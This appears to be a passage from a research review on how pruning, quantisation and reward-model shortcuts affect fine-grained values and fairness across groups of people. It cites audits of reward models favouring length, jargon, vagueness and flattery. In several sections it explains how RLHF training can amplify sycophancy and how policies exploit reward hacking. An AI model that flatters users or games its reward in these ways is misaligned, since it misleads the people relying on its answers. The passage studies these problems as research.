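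The researchers also looked for individual photographs whose most common label changed after pruning. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images. Eighty-five people then described a sample of changed and unchanged images without knowing which were which. They judged that 43.55% of the changed images required a fine-grained distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. This is the closest parallel in image classification to losing fine-grained values. But 20% of the changed images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Some of the label changes were therefore arbitrary choices between defensible answers.

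*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such losses fall on particular groups of people. The networks classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images, and blond women 14%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which networks wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.54% in relative terms, compared with 6.32% for women.

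These percentages look different when converted into actual error rates:

| Error | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Called blond when they are not | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Not called blond when they are | 62.65% → 67.9% | 19.09% → 26.8% |

The second row shows how pruning affected the rare cases. The original network already missed almost two thirds of blond men, and pruning raised that share by about five percentage points. It raised the share of blond women missed by almost eight points. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both men and women. Pruning did harm the rare group, but most of the errors on that group were there before pruning.

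Later work suggests that moderate pruning is often harmless. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that image networks can lose more than 90% of their weights without becoming less accurate or much more biased. Bias clearly increased when 95% to 99.5% of the weights were removed, but only for some attributes.

### Shrunk language models

Compression does not always remove rare patterns, such as obscure facts, first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 pruning and quantisation methods to three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on questions grouped by the popularity of their subjects. The compressed models were still most accurate on popular subjects, but on one of the two question sets they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. The difference was small for most 4-bit versions.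 When the researchers removed a fixed number of weights from every small block, the share of accuracy kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than the share kept across all subjects.

One possible reason is selection. If a model has learned few obscure facts, it may answer only the easiest questions about them, and those answers could also survive compression best. Whatever the cause, a pattern's rarity in the world does not reliably predict whether a shrunk model will lose it, and how securely the original model had learned the pattern may matter more.

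The same study found that averages can hide changes in how models treat groups. Under one 3-bit method, a model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women, leaving the overall figure almost unchanged. Under one pruning method, the preference fell by 53 points in sentences about secretaries, compared with 2 points overall. Such estimates are imprecise because they rest on few test items, and the 95% interval for the fall in the secretary sentences was 14 to 78 points.

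Other tests of stereotypes disagree. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models began giving stereotyped answers to questions where they had previously given none, and gave more of them as precision fell, although the Qwen2.5 family was much more resistant. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports wider disparities between groups in generated text but little change in the underlying probabilities. *Quantization Amplifies Determinism, Not Bias* (2026) found that stereotypes did not strengthen, but that an 8-billion-parameter model's answers became less varied, mentioning Toyota more often and Honda less. Larger models kept their variety of content and changed only in style. A loss of variety could plausibly lead to a loss of minority views, since less common answers disappear even when no particular group is targeted.

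The evidence that compression harms small groups is strongest for languages. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, reduced models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3-bit weights. Perplexity (uncertainty about the next word) rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Adding a small correction for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's parameters, reversed 70% to 83% of the increase for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. This is close to what would prove that a preference for simplicity causes erasure, because the ability returned when the model regained a little capacity. But the corrections needed further training, and they recovered only 17% to 28% of the accuracy lost on a test of knowledge.

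Larger models lose less quality when shrunk. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) covered 55 language pairs and models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The largest models translated well even with few bits per weight, while those below 10 billion parameters lost quality, especially in languages with little training text. The language that loses the most quality also depends on the model. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026), a small Gemma model lost 11.4% on Arabic and 3.9% on Hindi, while a small Qwen model lost only 2.7% on Arabic but scored below chance on Hindi.

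Some of this damage comes from unrepresentative data rather than from using too few bits. Many quantisation methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared samples in different languages and found that a multilingual one gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages. A developer can therefore protect small languages to some extent without making the model file larger.

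Distillation has had less testing of this kind, but a small example from outside language shows that it can preserve parts of a skill while losing the whole. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) distilled a maze-solving network into one an eighth of its size. The original solved 86.8% of mazes. The smaller network filled in 87.3% of individual cells correctly but solved no mazes. A value that depends on several details at once could be lost in the same way even if the score for each detail stayed high, though no experiment here tested that on preferences.

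### Shrunk reward models

Reward models often run with 4-bit weights, because developers use them to score large numbers of replies. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compared full-precision and 4-bit versions of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and of three language models that judge replies in writing. Reducing the weights to 4 bits, called quantisation, changed which reply won in 1.1% to 12.3% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy sometimes changed by as little as 0.03 points, because quantisation fixed about as many errors as it introduced.

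The changes were concentrated in pairs with nearly equal scores. If quantisation adds random noise of typical size s to the gap m between two replies' scores, the chance that the order reverses is about

Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of half the noise reverses 31% of the time, a gap equal to the noise 16%, and a gap twice as large 2%. The formula predicted somewhat too many reversals for every ordinary reward model and did not work for the written judges. The share of pairs with gaps small enough to be at risk fell from 25% in small models to 7% in larger ones.

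If s is 0.2, noise would almost never reverse a pair that splits people 75 to 25, which has a score gap of about 1.1. It would reverse the earlier case of a minority with very strong preferences, which split 54 to 46 with a gap of 0.16, about one time in five. Fine-grained values are also at risk if a model gives them only small differences in score. But a reversal on a closely contested pair could favour the minority as easily as the majority, so these results show that quantisation makes close decisions unreliable, not that it favours larger groups.

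RewardBench marks one reply in each pair as correct, so it can't show whose preferences a change affects. Running the same comparison on judgements labelled by group would be an unusually clean test of simplicity, because the two versions share their training data and differ only in the precision of their weights. Each group would need enough judgements to distinguish a real loss from chance. If quantisation changed 5% of decisions, and the changes were equally likely to help or hurt, a group's agreement rate would typically move by about 2.2 points over 100 comparisons and 0.7 points over 1,000. A real loss of two points would be fairly clear with 1,000 comparisons but not detectable with 100.

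## Superficial features and fine-grained values in reward models

Even at full precision, a reward model can miss subtle differences between replies because it responds to features that are easier to detect, such as length, layout or a confident tone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that compressing many qualities into one score can erase the difference between a good reply and a merely long one, and that training then favours the easier option.

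### How length becomes a shortcut

*DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and template-like expressions among the features that reward models often use as shortcuts. To see how length becomes one, suppose annotators care only about which reply answers the question more fully, and pick that reply 90% of the time. If the fuller reply is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, the longer reply wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

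of all comparisons. A reward model could therefore predict 74% of the choices by counting words, although nobody wanted length. On pairs where the shorter reply is the fuller one, it would agree with annotators only 10% of the time.

Judging fullness directly would save about 0.36 bits per comparison. By the break-even rule, a 10,000-bit description of fullness would therefore be worth adding after about 28,000 comparisons, or about 205,000 if length and fullness agreed in 98% of pairs.

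### Rewriting one feature at a time

It is hard to tell from ordinary data which feature a reward model responds to, because longer replies, for example, also tend to be more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

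They did this for five features, with 100 questions each, and asked three people to judge every pair. The choices of four reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with reward-model choices and −0.12 with human choices, so people slightly disliked the exaggerations that tended to raise reward-model scores.

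The values lost here belonged to the majority, so outvoting cannot explain the conflict. Missing information cannot explain it either, because the reward models received the full text of both replies.

Reward models conflicted with people much more on some features than on others. They favoured lists over prose in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually favoured lists too, so the two conflicted on only 12.6% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted on more than half. Reward models chose flattering replies only slightly less often than people did, but often on different questions, so they conflicted with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs.

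Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra comparisons in which the losing reply had an exaggerated feature.

| Feature | What the rewrite did | Change in conflict with people after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Added redundant phrases | −3.4 points |
| Structure | Turned prose into a list | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | Replaced plain words with technical ones | −17.1 points |
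| Sycophancy | Praised and agreed with the user | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | Replaced specific claims with many general ones | −22.8 points |

Average conflict fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The networks stayed the same size, so they already had enough capacity to judge jargon and vagueness more finely but had lacked examples that required it. The two increases are overcorrections, because the extra comparisons penalised lists and flattery, which the reward models had not been overrating.

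### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit its training data by memorising exceptions to a shortcut, without learning the value behind them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of a dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They defined its memorisation as

P(correct when included) − P(correct when left out)

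so a comparison that the model gets right with probability 0.9 after training on it and 0.3 otherwise scores 0.6.

In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the replies, the identity of those models was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular language models, and did badly on new pairs in which someone preferred a reply from a less popular one. Memorisation was also high for comparisons in which people chose a very brief reply, sometimes a single word. The reward models stored these as exceptions and still rewarded length on new prompts. They treated refusals similarly.

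In a second dataset, Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the replies to a given prompt, which removed the identity shortcut. The reward models did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people were recruited in a second wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a feature of how the data were collected. But the second wave was designed to recruit less educated people, so it is hard to distinguish this explanation from a real difference in preferences using these data.

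Memorisation was also highest where users strongly preferred one reply. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because subtle or controversial pairs need memorising more than obvious ones. The training objective partly explains the result for PRISM, because it included the strength of each preference. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models did not receive that information directly. These results are correlational and come from a one-billion-parameter model, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

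### Removing a feature from a trained model

If a reward model represents length in a simple way, a developer can remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five reward models. They averaged the final internal states for verbose replies, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction p of length one. They then replaced each internal state h with

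h′ = h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. For example, if p is (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

To measure length bias, they used school maths problems and checked how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
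| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model rewarded length, while the newer ones penalised it because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long replies and had overcorrected. In most of the newer models, removing the length direction restored an ability to judge correctness that the penalty had masked. DeBERTa had no such ability to restore, so its judgements of correctness returned to chance once length no longer affected its scores.

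Fein and colleagues call length a low-complexity bias, meaning that removing simple directions corrects much of it. They put two other biases in this class, one against expressed uncertainty and one towards answers in certain positions of a list. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and removing the directions cut this penalty to less than two points in every model. It reduced the position bias only in some models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell by less than a point.

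This treatment did not fix high-complexity biases. One was sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models, which correlated with scores at only about 0.1 on average but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The other was sycophancy: reward models accepted a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced helpful agreement too. On one set of questions, it cut Skywork-Llama-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 30.5% to 17.7%, but it also cut its acceptance of right suggestions when it did not know the answer, from 35.9% to 16.0%.

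### Harder to represent or harder to edit

Whether to agree with a user is a context-dependent value, because it depends on whether the user is right. A fixed penalty on agreement lowers the scores of right and wrong suggestions alike. Removing one direction cannot make the penalty vary with the information the reward model has about the question, which would be necessary to reject only the wrong suggestions. This explains why sycophancy is hard to edit, but the network might still represent the difference between right and wrong suggestions.

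Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the reward models' final internal states. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating verbose from concise replies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one. This suggests a problem of representation, because the reward is a weighted sum of the final state and can reflect a distinction only if some weighted sum reveals it.

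But the classifiers had to work across different questions, while a reward model only has to rank replies to the same question. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which had the classifier score of 0.77, still rejected wrong suggestions 76% of the time. The two models with the clearest separation were also the least likely to accept wrong suggestions, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that reward models contain finer judgements than their scores show. The method changes only the weights of the score head, so every internal state stays the same. It learns a direction for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and emoji use, and reduces the head's weight along that direction. For a linear score head, this is equivalent to removing the direction from h. The method is new in how it finds the directions, sets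 the strength of each edit and chooses which edits a new dataset needs without data on which replies people preferred there.

Edits that only reduced the influence of style raised the average accuracy of five reward models on the hard pairs of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. The information behind this improvement must therefore already have been in the models' internal states. On pairs from a public chatbot-comparison site where style conflicted with people's choices, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. This gain is larger, but it is weaker evidence of restored judgement because 50.8% is about chance. The edits stopped style from pushing scores toward the wrong response, but three of the five models still got more than half of these pairs wrong.

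The edits also affected what language models learned. When Liu and colleagues trained two language models with an edited reward model instead of the original, an AI judge's sycophancy ratings fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for one and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the other. Those ratings do not show whether the language models still accepted correct suggestions, so the trade-off that Fein and colleagues found may remain.

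A failed linear edit therefore shows that the right correction depends on context, but not that the network is too simple to represent that context. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues does not show whether the network is too simple in the case of sycophancy, because the flattering reply lost in all their extra examples, which also taught a blanket rule against flattery. A fairer test would include equal numbers of cases where agreement is right and where it is wrong, and compare networks of different sizes.

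Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty. Its replies became shorter as intended, but also more overconfident, and it answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, none of which reported enough evidence to rule out such substitution. Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of replies cannot reveal it, because the new shortcut may appear only in replies the trained language model writes.

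### When the prompt states the user's values

Reward models might do better if they were told what people value instead of having to infer it. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* using the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and immigration in more than 100 countries. They selected 18 combinations of values from real respondents and paired each with 16 combinations of style preferences, covering verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to produce 288 user profiles. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote replies that took opposite sides on a value, then rewrote them in different styles. A reward model received a profile and two replies, and had to pick the reply that suited the user.

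With a full profile, which included about 200 statements of the user's values, the best of six models chose correctly in just under 75% of cases. With only the relevant statements, which Ghate and colleagues call the oracle setting, accuracy exceeded 99%. The gap shows that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements in a long profile. The second figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly in the oracle setting. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search a profile better.

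In some pairs, one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt did not say which mattered more, the models chose the style match about 66% of the time and the values match about 34%, a gap of 32.8 points. This was not strictly an error, since the user had set no priority. The models still favoured style when the profile contained only four statements of each kind, so the long list of values was not the cause. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason in writing first raised its accuracy by five to six points when the prompt described values, and by less when it described only style. This is consistent with the idea that values take more work to recognise in a reply than tone.

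Without a profile, the models favoured secular replies, such as ones that gave little importance to God or national pride. About 54% of the survey's respondents fell on the traditional side, so the models were not simply following the majority. Ghate and colleagues attribute the lean to the text and annotators used to train the models, which would mean that unrepresentative data caused it, not a preference for simplicity. The survey also omits many values, including Indigenous world views, so the test cannot show how the models treat them.

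A reward model's high accuracy without a user profile does not show that it has learned personal values. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models reached 70% to 75% on its test without any information about the user, because personal preferences often overlap with general standards such as clarity. It attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that models cannot infer from surface cues.

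### Biased labels or biased learners

Reward models may also favour superficial features because annotators do. In 2,500 comparisons from the training data of the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, annotators chose the structured reply over the unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and the reply with jargon over the one without it 54.4% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis which found that people tend to prefer replies that match the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify such a bias. To a first approximation, a policy becomes more sycophantic if replies that endorse the user's belief have a higher average score than those that do not.

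The same happens with layout. If a reward model reproduced the 65.5% preference for lists exactly, a policy that began with an even split between lists and prose would, after training at β = 0.1, produce about 600 lists for every prose reply. This would happen even if the reward model had learned no shortcut.

The evidence from rewritten replies is also harder to interpret because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which reply scored higher and ignored the size of the lead. If two replies differ only in jargon, a reward model that exactly reproduces the labels' 54.4% preference for jargon will score the reply with jargon higher every time. Its choices will look far more biased than the labels, even though its predicted probabilities match them. Comparing those probabilities with the share of people who choose each reply would show whether the reward model had exaggerated the preference.

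A feature that predicts labels is not necessarily a bias. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the labels of RewardBench 2 without using a reward model and found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the preferred reply on safety questions. Refusing is presumably the right answer to many of those questions. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious only if it has no effect on the true reward once the other features are known, and they point out that preference data alone may not show whether a feature meets this definition.

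Matching replies on one superficial feature does not rule out reliance on another. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a test of which description of a person's emotions people prefer. A simple classifier that received only the replies' lengths and the names of the systems that wrote them scored 65.8, compared with 66.5 for a trained judge that read the text. The classifier still scored 64.4 on pairs of similar length, because the names carried most of the information. Shuffling the names reduced a classifier that used only them to 47.3, no better than ignoring the labels. In tests of video reward models, *IsoVRBench* (2026) found that the names of the two video generators alone predicted 74% to 78% of human choices. Those choices may be sound, since better systems produce better work, but a reward model can score well on such tests by identifying the system instead of judging the work.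 Using pairs from a single system would prevent this.

Researchers can measure bias in the labels by asking people to compare replies with the same substance but different styles. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements that come close to this. The judgements support the label explanation for lists, which people liked even in isolation. They support it less for vagueness. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training labels as in the new judgements, but the reward models favoured vague replies much more often than people did.

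Researchers could measure bias in the learner by simulating annotators whose values they know. In the earlier example, annotators care only about fullness, yet the longer reply wins 74% of comparisons. If a reward model trained on such labels scores a padded reply above an equally full short one, the annotators' values cannot be the reason. Training a larger network on the same comparisons would then show whether limited capacity was the cause, and adding comparisons would show whether the training data had contained too few exceptions.

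## How well reward models fit different groups of people

A reward model may fit some people's preferences much better than others'. To measure this, researchers need comparisons that record who made each choice. They can then calculate each group's agreement rate, the share of its pairwise choices that the reward model predicts correctly. The agreement gap is the difference between the agreement rates of the best-fitted and worst-fitted groups.

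Suppose three groups make 1,000, 200 and 20 choices, and a reward model correctly predicts 700, 130 and 11 of them. The agreement rates are 70%, 65% and 55%, so the gap between the highest and lowest is 15 points. The overall rate, 69%, doesn't show this gap. But if the model had correctly predicted two more of the smallest group's choices, that group's rate would have been 65% and the gap 5 points.

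An agreement gap can also remain when a reward model fits every group as well as possible. In the college example, a model that is given each student's income and uses separate scores for each income group predicts 80% of the better-off students' choices but only 70% of the low-income students', whose choices are less uniform.

### Nine reward models and 1,500 people

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit so far. It tested nine openly available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM's 8,011 conversations. PRISM's roughly 1,500 participants had also answered a survey about themselves and what they want from a chatbot. Their priorities differed most clearly by religion, location and ethnicity. Black participants, for example, tended to give more weight to creativity, diversity and personalisation.

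Participants had scored several replies to each of their messages. Li and colleagues turned these scores into pairwise choices, then calculated agreement gaps for nine attributes. The last column shows the number of models with statistically significant differences between groups at the 5% level.

| Attribute | People in the smallest group | Agreement gap, lowest to highest of nine models | Models with significant differences |
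|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 7.8–16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |

The three attributes with the largest gaps all include a group of fewer than ten people. PRISM has 711 non-religious participants and 458 Christians, but only six followers of folk religions, five Hindus and three Sikhs.

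### Why small groups inflate the gap

Chance tends to widen the measured gap between the best and worst groups, because it raises some groups' scores and lowers others'. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this gap and several other common measures of disparity are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Suppose a reward model predicts 65% of choices in each of ten groups, so the true gap is zero. With 100 choices per group, each observed rate is typically off by about 4.8 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst groups is nearly 15 points. With 1,000 choices per group, the expected gap is still more than 4 points.

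A rough calculation for PRISM again assumes that a reward model predicts 65% of every group's choices, that the choices are independent, and that each set of replies yields about 2.4 pairs. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 7 points between the ten religious groups, but only about 2 points between the nine regions. The smallest religion gap in the audit, 7.8 points, is close to the gap expected by chance. The gaps by location are harder to attribute to chance, since eight of the nine models had gaps of 5.1 to 8.1 points.

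Gaps of similar size can also have very different statistical support. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B had a religion gap of 10.1 points that was not significant (p = 0.217, meaning that chance would produce differences this marked about 22% of the time). FsfairX-LLaMA3 had a gap of 10.0 points with a p-value below one in ten million. A significant result shows only that the groups differ somewhere. The result could be significant because of a modest difference between Christians and non-religious people, while three Sikh participants determine the size of the gap. Li and colleagues' chi-squared test also treats every choice as independent, although many came from the same person, so the p-values are probably too low.

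Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups instead, because its error has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the bias. In the example with 100 choices per group, the observed variance would average about 23 squared points, all from sampling error, and the correction would reduce it to zero on average. Calculating error bars by resampling the data adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues correct for that too. On a dataset of incomes, the usual measures showed significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not.

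*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) shows a related problem with language models that predict how different groups would rate a text. Some groups had five annotators per item and others only one. Five ratings usually spread over several points of the scale, whereas a single rating gives a prediction only one point to match. When the researchers kept one random rating per group, most of the gaps between groups shrank substantially for base models (those not trained to follow instructions), and a few reversed. For instruction-tuned models, the gaps by race shrank but never reversed. The order of the groups was therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps.

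Another complication with PRISM is that participants wrote their own messages. If a group asked about more divisive subjects, or received replies that were closer in quality, its preferences would be harder to predict even if its members had the same values as everyone else.

### Scoring imagined perspectives, and a repair

Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the opinions of particular groups. They had GPT-4o answer questions from a set of 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalise internet gambling, in up to 50 words as a member of each group. A reward model then scored the answers. Non-religious answers scored higher, averaging −6.33, than Muslim (−7.08) and Buddhist (−7.23) ones, which fits the secular lean that Ghate and colleagues found with EVALUESTEER. Answers given as a non-binary person scored lower, averaging −6.02, than those given as a woman (−5.47)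 or a man (−5.57).

These scores depend on how GPT-4o portrays each group. If it makes a Buddhist sound vague or preachy, a low score may reflect the writing rather than the group's values. Li and colleagues checked the results by location against CIVICS, a collection of statements on civic issues from institutions in several countries. Both tests showed significant differences between locations, but the locations ranked differently. Answers written for North America scored near the top in the GPT-4o test, while Canadian statements scored near the bottom in CIVICS.

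To reduce such differences, Li and colleagues developed Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of GPT-4o answers that represent different groups and received very different scores, then continues training the reward model to minimise

(1 − λ) × average of (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, θ stands for the model's weights, and θ₀ stands for their original values. The left-hand term pulls the two scores together, and the right-hand term keeps the weights close to their original values. λ sets the balance between them.

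FaRM reduced the average agreement gap over the nine attributes from 5.9 to 3.4 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model. It also lowered scores on the four parts of RewardBench by 3 to 11 points, with the larger losses mostly in the Llama model.

A smaller gap between groups is an improvement only if the model fits the worst-fitted groups better. If a model predicts 70% of one group's choices and 60% of another's, replacing half of its predictions with coin flips gives 60% and 55%. The gap halves, but both groups are worse off. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that the models had fitted poorly and sometimes fell slightly for well-fitted ones, so FaRM did more than add noise. But its objective contains no information about what any group prefers. If Muslims and atheists each prefer answers from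 their own perspective, a model that scores those answers equally wrongly predicts that both groups are indifferent. With λ = 0, giving every answer the same score would satisfy the objective perfectly. FaRM therefore removes a distinction between perspectives, although fitting both groups would require a finer one.

### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, avoided invented answers by using survey questions that real people had answered. One source was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and the answers of 60 demographic groups. The other was PRISM. Seven reward models scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to one. The alignment between a model and a group is

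1 − (distance between their shares ÷ largest possible distance)

averaged over the questions. For answers with a natural order, the distance is the amount of opinion one would have to move, multiplied by how far it has to go. Suppose a group divides 50%, 30% and 20% between "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", and a model's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Moving 30% of the total by two steps gives a distance of 0.6. The maximum is 2, so the alignment is 0.7.

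Alignment with all PRISM participants together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for Pythia-7B. Alignment varied more between models than between groups, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and least similar for groups defined by education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). On average, the models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and badly with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

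Reward models could produce this result without having learned Southern opinions. The conversion into shares depends on the scale of the scores, so a model whose scores barely differ gives every answer about the same share. On a yes-or-no question, equal shares perfectly match a group that splits 50–50 but have an alignment of only 0.6 with a group that splits 90–10. A group with divided opinions could therefore rank highly with several models that have learned nothing about it. Comparing each model with one that always gives equal shares would show how much of the common ranking is due to this effect.

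Elle also tried to steer the models by adding demographic information to the prompt. The prompt either described the person, instructed the model to answer as a member of the group, or included a survey question about the attribute with the person's answer. The effects were small (0.064 to 0.148 on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small), and most models matched the target groups better without steering. But in EVALUESTEER, newer models usually chose the right reply when the prompt listed the relevant values. A label such as "female" gives a model much less information about what someone wants, and Elle's models had not been trained to use it.

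Demographic information in a prompt can change a reward model's scores without making them fit the group better. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gives an identical reply a higher score when the prompt describes a white or male person. If the bonus is the same for every reply to a prompt, it cancels out when training compares those replies. More importantly, for each version of the prompt, the model gives higher scores to replies written for that version, so training rewards a policy for treating the groups differently.

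### Do better reward models treat groups more equally?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models that do well on RewardBench are also fairer. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared academic fields and found that they are. They collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics and economics, and had eight reward models score each abstract as a response to a prompt asking for an abstract to go with its title. Because experts wrote all the abstracts, Song and colleagues assumed that they were equally good and that a fair model would give every field the same average score.

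All eight models' scores differed significantly between fields. To compare models, Song and colleagues divided the gap between each model's highest and lowest field averages by its overall average. The two top-ranked models on RewardBench had the smallest relative gaps, 12.5% for Nemotron-4-340B and 9.8% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. The other six ranged from 40% to 263% in absolute value.

Dividing by the mean makes these percentages hard to interpret, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If two fields average 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score changes no preference but reduces this to 9%. One model had a negative percentage because its average score was below zero. The F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them, does not have this problem. By that measure, Nemotron, the claim's most prominent example, had the second-largest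 differences of the eight models. Among the other seven, better-ranked models did tend to have smaller differences, so the claim still has some support.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether reward models prefer stereotypes. On StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with alternative continuations, each model chose between a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Among 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (rank correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52) more. For gender, the correlation was negative (−0.37) but just short of statistical significance. On WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation, RewardBench scores had almost no correlation with how strongly a model preferred either gender (−0.09).

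An overall score can hide these differences. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B looked almost neutral overall because it chose the stereotype in about 64% of gender pairs and 58% of occupation pairs, but in only 43% of race pairs. Even the good results for race and religion may have little to do with whatever makes a model score well on RewardBench. Their correlations with RewardBench scores disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each model only with others built on the same family of language models.

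Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model less sensitive to context. InternLM2-7B avoided racial and religious stereotypes most strongly of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. It also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, whereas the other four chose the coherent sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs. An explicit instruction to continue the text removed this preference but made the model favour stereotypes overall.

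ArmoRM-Llama3-8B appears in three of these audits, and its results show how little one measure reveals about another.

| What the audit measured | Result for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|
| Agreement gap by religion (Li and colleagues) | 8.4 points, significant |
| Agreement gap by gender (Li and colleagues) | 2.3 points, not significant |
| Difference in average score between academic fields (Song and colleagues) | Smallest of eight models |
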